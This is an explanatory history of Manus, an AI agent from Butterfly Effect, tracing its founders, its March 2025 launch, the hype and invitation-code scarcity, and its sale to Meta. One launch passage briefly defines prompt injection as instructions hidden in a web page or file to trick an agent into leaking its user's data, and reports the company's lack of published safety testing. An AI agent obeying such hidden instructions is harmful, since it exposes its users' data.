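# Manus: the rise of a viral AI agent, from its launch in March 2025 to its sale to Meta

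## What Manus is, and what AI agents could do in early 2025

Manus is an AI agent, a program that takes a written instruction, carries it out on its own computer in the cloud and returns a finished result, such as a report or a working website. Butterfly Effect, a Chinese-founded company better known as Manus, released the agent in March 2025.

A writer for United Nations University tried Manus that spring, just after Meta published Llama 4, a family of AI models. The writer asked for a critical analysis covering the objections to Meta's approach to open release, whether the test results were trustworthy, how to get the models, and why the one called Behemoth existed only in a blog post. According to the university's *Beyond Chatbots*, Manus started a browser within seconds, made a to-do list that it updated as it worked, and searched research papers, developer forums and news articles. About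 fifteen minutes later it had produced a detailed report without citations. When the writer pointed this out, Manus produced a new version with numbered references, and after one more request it linked each citation to its reference. It also offered to build a website for the findings. The writer was delighted, but found that the analysis leaned towards criticism of Llama 4 and repeated Reddit posts claiming inside knowledge of benchmark manipulation without enough warning that nobody had verified them.

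Meta bought Manus in December 2025. By then the company had moved from China to Singapore and reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is subscription income scaled up to a full year. Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) put the reported price at $2 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the parties to undo the sale, and on 1 September Manus announced that it was operating independently again. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) confirmed that the original founders were back in charge.

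### Models, tools and agents

Manus, like every product in this section, is built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph, a plan or a piece of computer code. Model use is also billed by the token, for both input and output.

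A model's context is all the text it receives when it makes its next choice. In a conversation, this includes any instructions the developer has put at the start, the earlier replies and the user's question. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training.

A simple chatbot gives the user a text box for writing to such a model. The model answers each message, then does nothing until the user writes again. The chatbot can explain how to research Llama 4, but the user has to open the websites and paste the findings back in.

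An agent lets a language model act by writing tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of text in an agreed format that requests one action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software performs the action and adds the result to the model's context. The model then reads the longer context and writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

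This arrangement makes long tasks expensive because the model rereads the earlier results at every step. If each of twenty actions adds a thousand tokens, the model reads about 19,000 tokens before choosing the twentieth action and about 190,000 over the whole task, not counting the original instruction. Mistakes also stay in the context, so a wrong assumption at step three is part of the text on which the model bases step four.

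Manus works in a sandbox, which *Welcome*, the opening page of its documentation, describes as a virtual computer with internet access and a file system, where the agent can install software and create its own tools. A virtual computer is a program that behaves like a separate machine, so a large server can run many at once and delete each one after use. E2B, the firm that supplies them to Manus, builds them on a lightweight kind that Amazon's cloud division first developed, and they can run for hours. Tao Zhang, a Manus co-founder, told E2B that the agent uses 27 different tools and needs a whole computer because running bits of code is not enough. Much of its work there still involves code. heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* mentions a promotional video in which Manus writes a small Python program to work out the budget for a house move.

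Since the machine is in the cloud, a user can close the laptop and come back later. Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* pointed out that this also means the user's data sits on somebody else's computer.

The more useful difference between an agent and a chatbot is one of degree: how many steps the system takes before a person looks at the work. The Llama 4 report took a quarter of an hour of unsupervised steps. Some researchers thought the trend toward longer unsupervised work was dangerous, and Axios quoted four of them, at the AI company Hugging Face, who had recently argued that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed." The company behind Manus draws a firmer line between agent and chatbot, and academic writers have adopted its language. *From Mind to Machine* (Shen and Yang, 2025) describes Manus as a bridge between "mind" and "hand", the meaning of its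 Latin name. But by early 2025 ChatGPT could also make tool calls, searching the web and running code in the middle of a conversation. MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus* distinguished Manus by its use of several models, among them Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Chatbots usually rely on one family of models, but an agent can also run on a single model.

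### The agents that came before

Agents built on language models were two years old when Manus appeared. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 wrote a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. By default, AutoGPT waited for the user's approval before running the command and feeding the result back to GPT-4. Programmers were fascinated, but few got much finished work out of it. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, which a few web pages would fill. A developer who compared AutoGPT with Manus on the blog kuber.studio wrote that AutoGPT often needs oversight and sometimes gets stuck in loops.

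The American start-up Cognition chose a narrower job, and in March 2024 it presented Devin as an AI software engineer. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox. Programming suits an agent because the agent can run its code and see whether it works. Cognition tested Devin on a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and reported that it solved 13.86 percent of them without help. The best earlier system had solved 1.96 percent. Of the agents that came before Manus, Devin is the most similar in construction. Manus has much the same tools and uses them for tasks outside programming.

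A good deal of office work takes place in programs with buttons and menus. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a test feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate such programs. The model received a picture of the screen and replied with an action, such as moving the pointer to certain coordinates, clicking or typing. Software performed the action and sent back a new picture. Anthropic offered the feature to developers and warned them that it was error-prone. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the model scored 14.9 percent when it worked from screenshots alone, while people score a little over 72 percent.

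OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which it first sold only to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator also worked from pictures of the screen, but inside a web browser that OpenAI hosted, and its model scored 38.1 percent on OSWorld. It was meant for errands, and the travel-industry site PhocusWire noted that it could search for something and complete the transaction. Its named partners included Booking.com, Priceline and Uber. Ten days after Operator, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that read the web for five to thirty minutes and then wrote a report with citations, but could not place an order or put up a website.

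Most of the capabilities Manus used were already on the market when it launched, about a month after Deep Research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Manus Matters* (2025) noted within days that OpenAI, Anthropic and numerous start-ups had already released general computer-using agents, although a Manus co-founder called his product the first general AI agent. Manus combined these capabilities, so a single request could lead to web research, then to a program that processed the findings, then to a website that displayed them. OpenAI later built a similar product, ChatGPT Agent, by merging Operator, Deep Research and code execution, according to *Manus at $90M/year*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

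The early Manus did less than Operator in one respect, because it planned trips but did not book them. Manus (2025) displayed an example on its home page in which the prompt asked for a seven-day itinerary for a trip from Seattle to Japan in April, and a handbook with maps, descriptions of the sights and some essential Japanese phrases. Manus browsed Tripadvisor, Japan-Guide and other travel sites and delivered both, but booked nothing. Tech.co's *What Is Manus AI?* adds that the plan marked places along the route as a "Proposal Opportunity" for the couple. The kuber.studio blogger, who had Manus plan a family holiday in Singapore and Malaysia, received a full itinerary with a budget and a web page to take along, and listed the lack of bookings first among the things to improve.

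A web page called *7-Day Itinerary* is probably a copy of the Japan handbook, since it includes the proposal spots and the flight home to Seattle, though nothing on it identifies Manus as the maker. If it is a copy, it is a good example of what agents produced at the time. It includes ticket prices, temple etiquette and the Japanese for "will you marry me?", but it covers nine days instead of seven and gives an exchange rate of 110 to 120 yen to the dollar, when the real rate in early 2025 was around 150. A traveller who used that rate to convert prices to dollars would have overestimated them by a quarter or more.

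Agents have improved a lot since. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, on an easier set of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 85 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the desktop benchmark, according to a table that R&D World (2026) published in June.

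### DeepSeek and the next Chinese product

Manus was an invitation-only preview from a little-known company, and it became international news largely because of what another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had done six weeks earlier. The state of the technology does not explain the attention it received.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's similar model, o1, on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. It also seemed very cheap to develop. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of the final training run for the model R1 was built on at about $5.6 million. Many people took that figure for the total cost, though it excluded earlier research and experiments. Within a week DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia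 lost almost $600 billion in market value.

Until then, many in the West had assumed that the best models required budgets as large as those of American companies, and that American limits on chip exports would keep Chinese developers well behind. After R1, investors and officials were watching for the next surprise from China, and Manus looked like one. Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) wrote in *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* that Manus was again raising questions about the American lead, this time in a type of product on which American companies had bet heavily. Axios reported alarm among some American observers, and MIT Technology Review reported that some people were already calling Manus "the second DeepSeek."

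The comparison with DeepSeek is weak on the technical side. DeepSeek trains its own models and publishes research papers and the models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. Rai and colleagues observed that Butterfly Effect had published no detailed papers, code or weights. Both companies' products were cheap to develop, but Manus was cheap because it ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Qwen, which other companies had paid to train. The Foundation for American Innovation thought the analogy confused more than it clarified, because DeepSeek is a frontier laboratory that aims to build artificial general intelligence. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company could train a model close to the best American ones, whereas Manus was evidence that a Chinese team could quickly design a product people wanted on top of an American model. Manus also depended on Anthropic, which could withdraw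 Claude.

Manus arguably gave Western users more reason to worry about privacy than DeepSeek did. Anyone with the right hardware can download DeepSeek's models and run them without sending data to China, but Manus ran only in its maker's cloud, where it worked on files that users uploaded. Luiza Jarovsky, a privacy expert quoted by Axios, noted that the company seemed to have its team in China and a legal entity in Singapore, and asked where its servers were and whether any data went to China.

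## The founders and the company before Manus, 2022 to early 2025

Butterfly Effect had been selling a product built on other companies' models for two years before it released Manus. Three people led the work on Manus: Xiao Hong ("Red" in English), the chief executive; Ji Yichao ("Peak"), the chief scientist; and Zhang Tao, the head of product.

### Xiao, Ji and Zhang

Xiao graduated from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan in 2015. He said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Manus* that his "academic performance was quite poor", so he teamed up with more technically skilled classmates. They built tools for WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that companies also use to publish articles and deal with customers. He now advises students to take their most talented classmates out for meals as often as they can, because recruiting them after graduation costs more.

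In 2015 Xiao founded Nightingale Technology, which made Yiban Assistant, a tool for managing WeChat accounts. He followed it in 2019 with Weiban Assistant, for the business version of WeChat. When a rival called WeTool closed in 2020, Weiban became the usual replacement. Tencent, which owns WeChat, invested in Weiban, according to Pandaily's *Manus Development Team Monica Completes A New Round of Financing*. Minglue Technology, a Chinese data company, later bought Weiban, and Xiao left Minglue in 2022 to start another company.

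Ji's father was a physics professor at Peking University, and his mother started companies in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. While still at school, Ji wrote Mammoth, a web browser for the iPhone. It was briefly the most downloaded browser of its kind in China, according to *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025), an Innovators Under 35 profile from MIT Technology Review. Du (2025), in *How Will AI Agents Transform Everyday Work and Life?*, put the downloads at more than 500,000. Mammoth earned Ji more than $300,000, according to *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on an interview with him.

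AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus* reports that Ji graduated from the High School Affiliated to Peking University, which let him skip classes he disliked. ChinaTalk reports that he dropped out of high school at 17 to work on Mammoth, but AI Proem's account is more likely to be right because it draws on Ji's own interviews.

Mammoth brought Ji to the attention of Sequoia China, a venture capital firm now called HSG or HongShan. One of its partners introduced him to Xu Xiaoping, a co-founder of the investment firm ZhenFund, who invested 1.5 million yuan. In 2012 Ji founded Peak Labs, where he built a search engine called Magi. He thought that a page of ten links would not work on small screens or for spoken questions. Magi extracted statements from web pages, such as "Wuhan is the capital of Hubei", and joined them into a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations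 between them, which it could search for an answer. Ji trained the language models for this himself. He says that by 2018 they could take in about 16,000 tokens at once, twice as many as the standard version of GPT-4 five years later.

Peak Labs was sold in 2022. Ji worked on language models at another start-up and spent some time as an entrepreneur in residence, a post in which an investment firm supports a founder between companies. ChinaTalk writes that he joined Xiao in late 2022, but Xiao said that Ji and Zhang both joined in 2023 and that investors had helped to bring them in, according to ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time* (2025).

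Zhang had the most conventional career of the three. PMTalk's *From Zero to One* lists jobs in product strategy at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in business software at Sensors Data and Feishu. He then ran product at Light Years Beyond, an AI start-up founded by Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. In January 2024 Zhang's team released Dodoboo, a drawing app for children. A child drew on one side of the screen, and within about two seconds a finished picture with the same composition appeared on the other, without any written prompt. Some children made 100 to 200 pictures each. In an interview about the app, Zhang argued that because every use of an AI product costs its maker money, the product has to earn money early and can't build a huge audience first, as older internet companies did.

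Xiao makes the final decisions on strategy. Ji told an interviewer that he himself enjoyed only building things, and that Xiao's great strength was being "really normal" in an industry full of obsessives.

### Monica and the offer from ByteDance

Butterfly Effect was registered in Beijing in April 2022, according to company records, while Asia Times dates its founding to June. Both dates are before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Xiao has said that he "remained cautious" about GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that he never considered training a large model without a big enough business to support it.

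The company's first successful product was Monica, a browser extension released in March 2023. Xiao's original idea was "ChatGPT for Google". Monica could summarise or translate the page a user was reading, or help write a reply, without the user having to copy text into a separate chatbot. Because it had access to the page, it could also suggest something useful before the user typed a question. Xiao regarded this as the main advance over ChatGPT's empty text box.

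Monica soon offered a choice of models. In the spring of 2023 Xiao noticed the rapid growth of Poe, an app that gave its users access to chatbots from several companies. Critics call such products wrappers, or shells, because another company's model does the difficult part. Xiao told investors that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal", and within months Monica had added all the major models. By March 2025 the list included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

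Monica was free for light use, with paid subscriptions for heavier use. RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*, a 2025 conference announcement, credits Monica with 20 million users but does not mention how many paid. Ji has described Monica as a steady source of cash, which let the company develop Manus without being desperate for income.

Monica's customers were consumers outside China. Its website had versions in more than a dozen languages, including Japanese, Korean, Persian and Ukrainian, and did not mention a Chinese base. Xiao's explanation was that consumers abroad were "a larger, more commercially viable market". Zhang said in an interview that Data Phoenix published in July 2025 that the company never offered Monica in China because it relied on models from Anthropic and Google, whose terms did not allow it to serve certain countries. Both explanations are plausible, but the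 terms Zhang cited left the company less choice, since a Chinese launch would have required different models.

Selling abroad was awkward for the original team. Xiao said none of the founders had lived abroad for long when he started the company, and joked that everyone's English had peaked in high school. He believed the larger market would be worth the effort of learning to sell there.

The extension also gave the company a great deal of data. ChinaTalk noted that the extension requested broad access to the browser, including permission to log keystrokes. Xiao called the plug-in's data "critical" and expected private data and context to set Monica apart from competitors.

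In early 2024 ByteDance offered about $30 million for the company, planning to bring Monica's team and technology into Doubao, its family of AI products. Xiao refused. ChinaTalk stresses that Monica would have lost its separate position in the market, while Pandaily reports that the talks failed because Monica's side thought the price was unfair. Investors valued the company at nearly $100 million by the end of the year, so its objection to the price was reasonable.

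### From a browser to an agent

An extension is at a disadvantage because it runs inside another company's browser. Even a very successful one, such as the writing assistant Grammarly, is tiny compared with the platforms it runs on. Butterfly Effect therefore spent about six months developing its own browser with built-in AI. AI Proem dates this work to 2025, but that cannot be right, because the browser came before Manus, which launched in March of that year.

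In the planned browser, a small model on the user's computer would operate web pages. Running the model there would save money and keep the user's data private. *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* describes several problems with this approach. Models of around three billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer, were much worse than the best cloud models. The user and the AI also got in each other's way because both tried to control the same machine. The user was faster at short tasks, and the computer had to stay awake until the AI finished long ones.

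The project also had a commercial problem. The makers of Arc, a well-liked newcomer, had found that people rarely change browsers, and Monica already did much of what the new browser would do. Ji had similarly concluded after Mammoth that browsers suit large companies that can put them in front of users. The team gave up the project.

The team got the idea for Manus from watching people use Cursor, a code editor from an American start-up. A Cursor user can type a request in plain language, and a model writes or changes the code. The team noticed that people who could not program were using it to draw charts and process files. According to Summify, a site that condenses videos, the team concluded from Cursor's layout that these users cared about the panel that showed the result and ignored the one that showed the code, so a product for them could hide the code. Ji described programming as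 a general-purpose medium as well as a specialist trade. A model that can write and run programs can do many jobs unrelated to software.

The team began work on Manus in October 2024. They moved the browser to a computer in the cloud, which solved most of the practical problems. The AI and the user no longer had to share a pointer, users could switch off their own computers while the agent worked, and the agent could use the largest models available.

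Several Chinese companies were already trying to build a local equivalent of Cursor, and Ji wanted to do something else. Zhang wanted a product for people outside the technology industry, and thought it had to be general. He had judged many AI competitions, and every one had included a trip planner. The planners worked, but most people travel only once or twice a year. The maker of one would have to keep paying for advertisements to remind people that it existed, while a general agent could be useful every week.

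Manus' own *AI shouldn't just think, it should also do* describes an early prototype that took an hour to copy a product the team had spent more than a month building. The prototype found the data sources, gathered the data, designed the graphics and put up the website. In *Xiao Hong (Red)*, the blogger 立委 (2025) summarises a story Xiao told about the team asking the agent how many animals appeared at a certain moment in a YouTube video. The agent opened the video, skipped to the right moment on its own and examined the picture. Xiao said it felt like creating a life. The company chose its best examples, so neither story is a test, but they help explain why the team was confident enough to launch after about five months.

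The name Manus comes from the motto of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Mens et Manus*, Latin for "mind and hand". After visiting companies that trained models, Ji thought there were already too many of them. Butterfly Effect would leave training models (the mind) to those companies and build software that used the models to carry out tasks (the hand).

### Why the company rented its models

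At the start of the project, Ji had to choose between training an openly available model further to act as an agent and building an agent around the best commercial models. The second design would rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to take up a new task from the instructions and examples in its context, with no further training. Ji (2025) explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that he chose the commercial models because of what had happened at Peak Labs.

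When Ji was building Magi, a language model needed extra training for each new task. A round of training and testing often took weeks, even though the models were tiny by later standards. This was too slow for a start-up that was still finding out what its customers wanted. Ji's own models became "irrelevant overnight" after the arrival of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and Google's Flan-T5. The new models could do much of what he had trained his to do, using only a written instruction.

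Because Manus used other companies' models, its team could release an improvement within hours by changing the model's input, a practice called context engineering. The team could also switch models when a better one appeared. Ji compared progress in models to a rising tide and wanted Manus to be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed".

Magi's history supports only part of this argument, because a rented model would not have solved two of the problems Ji blamed for its failure in the later interview. The main one was that established search engines had far more data and more ways of getting it. The other was that the voice devices he had designed Magi for arrived too late.

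His colleagues agreed with him for their own reasons. Zhang pointed out that several laboratories now sold excellent models at reasonable prices, so Manus could use the best one for each task and avoid three to six months of extra training. Xiao compared the situation to the personal computer business, in which Intel kept making faster chips and Microsoft kept finding uses for the speed. He advised founders to guess what models would soon be able to do, build a product that needed those abilities and wait for a model that had them. Ji called building a model a "model lottery", because a company might spend heavily and lose to a better model, and even the winner might have nothing that people would pay for.

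The risk was that any improvement available to Manus was also available to its competitors, some of whom were its suppliers. Ji compared Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, and Manus to a cooked dish, which also depends on the cook's skill. But what Manus adds to a model is easier to copy than the model itself. Zhang accepted this in July 2025, the day after OpenAI released its own general agent. He said that a start-up's only protection was to work fast, and estimated Manus's lead at three months.

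Butterfly Effect trained some existing models further. According to Asia Times, the company promised in its launch video to release several that it had "specifically post-trained for Manus".

### The first investors

In March 2025 Xiao said that Butterfly Effect had raised more than $10 million in two rounds. The first came from ZhenFund, which had backed his previous company and put everything it earned from that investment into the new one. ZhenFund credits one of its partners, Yuan Liu, with writing the first cheque. HSG, Tencent and Wang Huiwen, Zhang's former employer, joined ZhenFund in the second round.

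Sources disagree about the date of the second round. ChinaTalk dates the investment by Tencent and HSG to 2023 and reports another round at the end of 2024, which valued the company at nearly $100 million. Asia Times dates the Tencent and HSG investment to 2024. Pandaily reported in March 2025 that a round led by Tencent had closed, after talks in 2024.

The best supported date for the investment by Tencent and HSG is the end of 2024, probably November. ChinaTalk's version would make three rounds, counting ZhenFund's first investment, but Xiao counted two. The valuation in SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) also supports this date. It put the company's value after the investment at $100 million, which matches ChinaTalk's figure for the end of 2024. Pandaily may have reported the round some months after the investors agreed to it. SiliconANGLE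 gives about $10 million for this round alone, while Xiao's total covers both rounds, so ZhenFund's first investment was probably small.

ZhenFund, Tencent and HSG gave up their shares in the sale to Meta. After China ordered the sale reversed, they and the founders bought shares back from Meta at a valuation of $2 billion, according to 雷达财经's *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (2026). All three also invested in a new funding round that Manus announced in October 2026.

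Part of the company's structure was already outside mainland China. Pandaily found that Xiao left the shareholder list of the original Beijing company in March 2023, and that a Hong Kong company called Butterfly Effect owned all of a second Beijing company, registered that July. Most of the staff were still in China. When Manus launched, Butterfly Effect was advertising 20 jobs on the recruitment site Zhipin.com, and Fortune reported that it offered engineers up to 560,000 yuan (about $77,000) a year.

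## The launch of March 2025 and how it spread

Butterfly Effect introduced Manus in a video of nearly four minutes, which Ji posted on X on 5 March 2025. According to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, it was already the early hours of 6 March in China, which is probably why reports give both dates. The company also put the video on YouTube and opened a website full of examples, but only people with an invitation code could use the agent.

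### The video

Ji presented the video in English. He said the team had spent the past year "quietly building what we believe is the next evolution in AI", and he introduced Manus as "the first general AI agent". That year probably includes time spent on the abandoned browser, since the team had begun work on Manus only in October. He argued that other AI systems stop at producing ideas, while Manus delivers results. He also called it "potentially a glimpse into AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people at most kinds of mental work.

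The video shows Manus doing three jobs. In one, it screens applicants for a reinforcement learning engineer post, a specialist role in training AI systems by trial and error. According to Yicai Global's *The AI agent concept plate is up and down* (2025), Manus opened the user's uploaded compressed file, went through the CVs and noted the important details. It returned a ranking, profiles of the relevant candidates and the criteria it had used, and made a table when the user asked for one. The user could add more CVs while it was working and have it remember preferences for next time.

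Manus then looked for a home in New York for a buyer who cared about safety, schools and price. Jiemian News' *Manus* (2025) reported that Manus wrote a Python program to compare listings with the buyer's budget and put its findings in a report. In the last demonstration, it fetched financial data on several shares, calculated how closely they moved together and published the results on a website.

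All three jobs produce a result that viewers can understand at a glance, and none requires the agent to pay for anything or deal with another person. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, pointed out in *Why Manus Matters* that the jobs are also in hiring, housing and finance, which are heavily regulated. More than fifteen American states were considering laws that might have required an impact assessment from someone who used an agent to rank job applicants.

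Manus later said the video cost $24.80, which covered a subscription to an editing tool and the music rights. The figure excludes the working time of the people who made it, but it is believable for a video that is mostly Ji talking and screen recordings.

The company disclosed little about itself at launch. Yicai Global found no profile of the team and no mention of Monica on the website. The company had not published anything about safety either, such as tests against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to trick an agent into revealing its user's data. In a discussion on ChinaTalk, the writer Rohit Krishnan said he had looked for any remark by Xiao on safety and found none. Ball, another participant, thought the lack of guardrails was probably part of what made Manus better than Operator. OpenAI risked investigations and damage to its reputation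 if an agent misbehaved, while an unknown start-up had much less to lose.

### The first week

The video and the initial version of the product were in English, but Manus caught on first in China. By midday on Thursday, the video had almost 200,000 views on X, according to Outlook Business' *Manus AI*. The website crashed under the traffic. CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, covered the launch the same day. By midnight, a topic about Manus having a founder born in the 1990s had 27.8 million reads on the social network Weibo, according to Global Times' *'Another DeepSeek moment'?* (2025). On Rednote, another Chinese social network, a topic about why Manus had gone viral overnight had 8.15 million views, Dao Insights reported.

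Chinese commentators immediately compared Manus with DeepSeek. Cheng (2025) reported in *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek* that many people on social media were calling Manus "the second disruptor after DeepSeek". Jiemian News noticed that grand phrases once reserved for DeepSeek, such as "national-level innovation", had reappeared. An AI engineer with no connection to the company complained to Nikkei Asia that people now hyped anything to do with Chinese AI, and worried that this would disrupt the field's normal development.

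Investors bought shares in Chinese companies connected with AI agents. Yicai Global reported that on 6 March one stock rose 30 percent, several rose 20 percent and others rose 10 percent, each reaching its maximum permitted daily gain. Alibaba had just released a new reasoning model with features for agents, which also contributed to the rise.

By Friday, the launch had met a lukewarm reception overseas, according to KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek startup Manus becomes China's latest AI darling*, a reprint of the Nikkei Asia article. The video had about 28,000 views on YouTube that morning, and X had suspended the company's account for an unspecified "rule violation".

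That changed over the weekend, as people in the Western AI business got access and wrote about it. On Saturday, 8 March, Victor Mustar, head of product at Hugging Face, called Manus "the most impressive AI tool I've ever tried" and its abilities "mind-blowing", in a post quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Debut of Manus AI digital assistant from China causes stir*. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, also praised Manus.

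According to KrASIA (2025), Deedy Das of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures wrote on LinkedIn that Manus had helped him analyse Tesla's shares and done two weeks of professional-level work in about an hour. His firm was a large investor in Anthropic, whose model Manus relied on. When Axios covered the launch on Monday, 10 March, it also reported the excitement in China.

Codes seem to have gone mainly to people with an audience. In China, people rushed to the website after technology influencers with early access posted about Manus. Ball, who got no code and had to borrow somebody's account, had the impression that the company was focusing on high-profile influencers.

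An invited user could run a task and then publish a replay, a web page where anyone could follow the agent's steps without an invitation code. The company's website had a gallery of examples, including the trip to Japan, an analysis of Tesla's shares and a school lesson on momentum. In Manus's own account of launch day, engineers crowded round a chart shared by a user, which plotted photographs of NBA players by their points and shot attempts.

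Replays gave people without an invitation code better evidence of the agent's abilities than a promotional video could, because they showed the websites and commands it had used. They were still a poor sample of its work, since the company chose which replays to show in its gallery and users were more likely to publish tasks that had gone well.

Shawn Wang, who runs Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, told ChinaTalk that he was somewhat suspicious of the "influencer-only invite codes and people writing breathless threads". He had seen the same thing many times with agents, though he acknowledged that people seemed able to use this one. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, was more admiring and thought the company had played "the global influencer marketing game" better than any Western maker of agents, except perhaps Cognition when it launched Devin.

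### Views, members and the waiting list

Published view counts for the video range from 200,000 to more than a million. Outlook Business reported almost 200,000 views by Thursday noon, and Global Times reported 370,000 about twenty hours after Ji posted the video. Luu (2025), in *New Chinese AI agent Manus sparks industry buzz*, reported more than 200,000 shortly after the release. These three figures could easily be points on one rising count.

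Flensted (2025), in *Latest Manus AI stats*, reported that the video had more than a million views in under twenty hours, citing an article on the blogging site Medium. That is hard to reconcile with Global Times' figure for the same period. Sacra also gives over a million, but without a date, so the video most likely passed a million some days later. Views on X are a weak measure in any case, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen.

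The company also ran a community on the chat service Discord. Flensted reported that it had more than 138,000 members within days of the launch, and Xataka On's *Move Over, DeepSeek* put the number at nearly 170,000 after a week. Most members had probably not used Manus, since only a handful of developers appeared to have access codes on 6 March.

On 12 March the company announced on X that two million people had joined the waiting list in seven days. LatestLY's *Chinese AI Startup Manus AI Announces 2 Million People Joined Waitlist* (2025) reproduced the post. Joining took about a minute. The Windows Club's *How to get Manus AI invitation code* explained that applicants gave an email address and a reason for wanting Manus, and could add their profession. The figure comes from the company, and a person with two email addresses could presumably have joined twice. Nobody on the list had paid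 or promised to pay, so the figure is better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay.

### What people asked for a code

People who did not want to wait looked for codes on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. On 6 March, according to Global Times, CCTV found sellers there asking between 999 yuan ($137) and 50,000 yuan ($6,900), and some refused to bargain. Cheng reported a price of nearly 100,000 yuan ($13,800) on the same day, and Dao Insights gave a range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The highest figure was more than two months' pay at the top of the salary scale Butterfly Effect was offering its own engineers.

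The figures from CCTV and Dao Insights were asking prices. Cheng wrote that people were reselling codes for nearly 100,000 yuan. Nikkei Asia said codes were "reportedly" resold for up to 50,000 yuan, and TechNode's *Chinese AI agent platform Manus opens public registrations* (2025) said "reportedly" up to 100,000. None of the three identified a buyer or a completed sale. Somebody may well have paid a large sum for a code, but there is no documented sale at 50,000 yuan, let alone 100,000.

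Sellers can ask any price, and absurd prices get noticed. The most expensive offers were a hundred times the price of the cheapest for much the same thing, which suggests that no market price had formed. Yet TechNode was still repeating the highest figure on 13 May, the day the company ended the invitation system.

### The dispute over scarcity

Critics soon suspected that the company was keeping codes scarce on purpose. In *Manus faces backlash over scarcity tactics, but AI agent revolution just began*, Li called Manus a prime example of companies "capitalizing on artificial scarcity to drive revenue". The claim about revenue is weak because Manus was not yet charging its users.

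TechFinitive's *Manus proves Chinese can hype AI just as much as the US* reported a more plausible version, that the company used the shortage to attract attention, which could bring in money later. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried Manus, told Fortune it was "a half-finished product" and thought the company hoped to attract investors by being first.

Zhang had answered for the company in a WeChat post on 6 March. He wrote that the team had "completely underestimated everyone's enthusiasm" and had never sold codes or spent money on marketing. He explained that the launch was meant to be one step in a gradual release, so the team had set aside only "demo-level server resources". He asked for patience with a start-up of a few dozen people, who had been working through the night.

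Much of the evidence supports him. The website crashed, and early users complained that Manus was slow and sometimes stopped before finishing a task. If the company had only been pretending to be short of capacity, it would have wanted the few influential people it invited to have a smoother experience. Some Chinese AI specialists thought the publicity was excessive, but others found it understandable that a small team would use invitation codes to save computing power.

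Manus was also expensive to run. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that the company paid Anthropic an average of $2 per task and kept costs down by limiting invitations. At that price, one free task for each of the two million people on the waiting list would have cost $4 million. Butterfly Effect had raised little more than $10 million since its founding, so a lack of money may have restricted access as much as a lack of servers did.

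The company had raised more money by the time it opened registration to everyone in May, but it still limited use of the agent. TechNode reported that new users got 1,000 points, enough for three tasks at 300 points each, and then one free task a day.

The shortage was therefore almost certainly real, but it does not explain who got the codes. Butterfly Effect could have handed them out in order of application or by lottery, but it seems to have given many to people with large followings so that each task would reach as many viewers as possible. This was marketing, though it cost little beyond the computing and so is compatible with Zhang's statement about the marketing budget. The team had prepared a polished video in English and invited influencers to try the product, so it probably expected a rush, though the crash suggests it expected a much smaller one.

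### "The first general AI agent"

Ji's claims about Manus became stronger as other people repeated them. Luu noted that Forbes had called it "the world's first fully autonomous AI agent", and Dao Insights found people calling it the world's first AGI, though Ji had spoken only of a potential glimpse of AGI. That December, Amazon's press release *Manus Selects AWS to Power General-Purpose AI Agent Serving Millions Globally* (2025) repeated the "fully autonomous" description of Manus, a customer of Amazon's cloud business.

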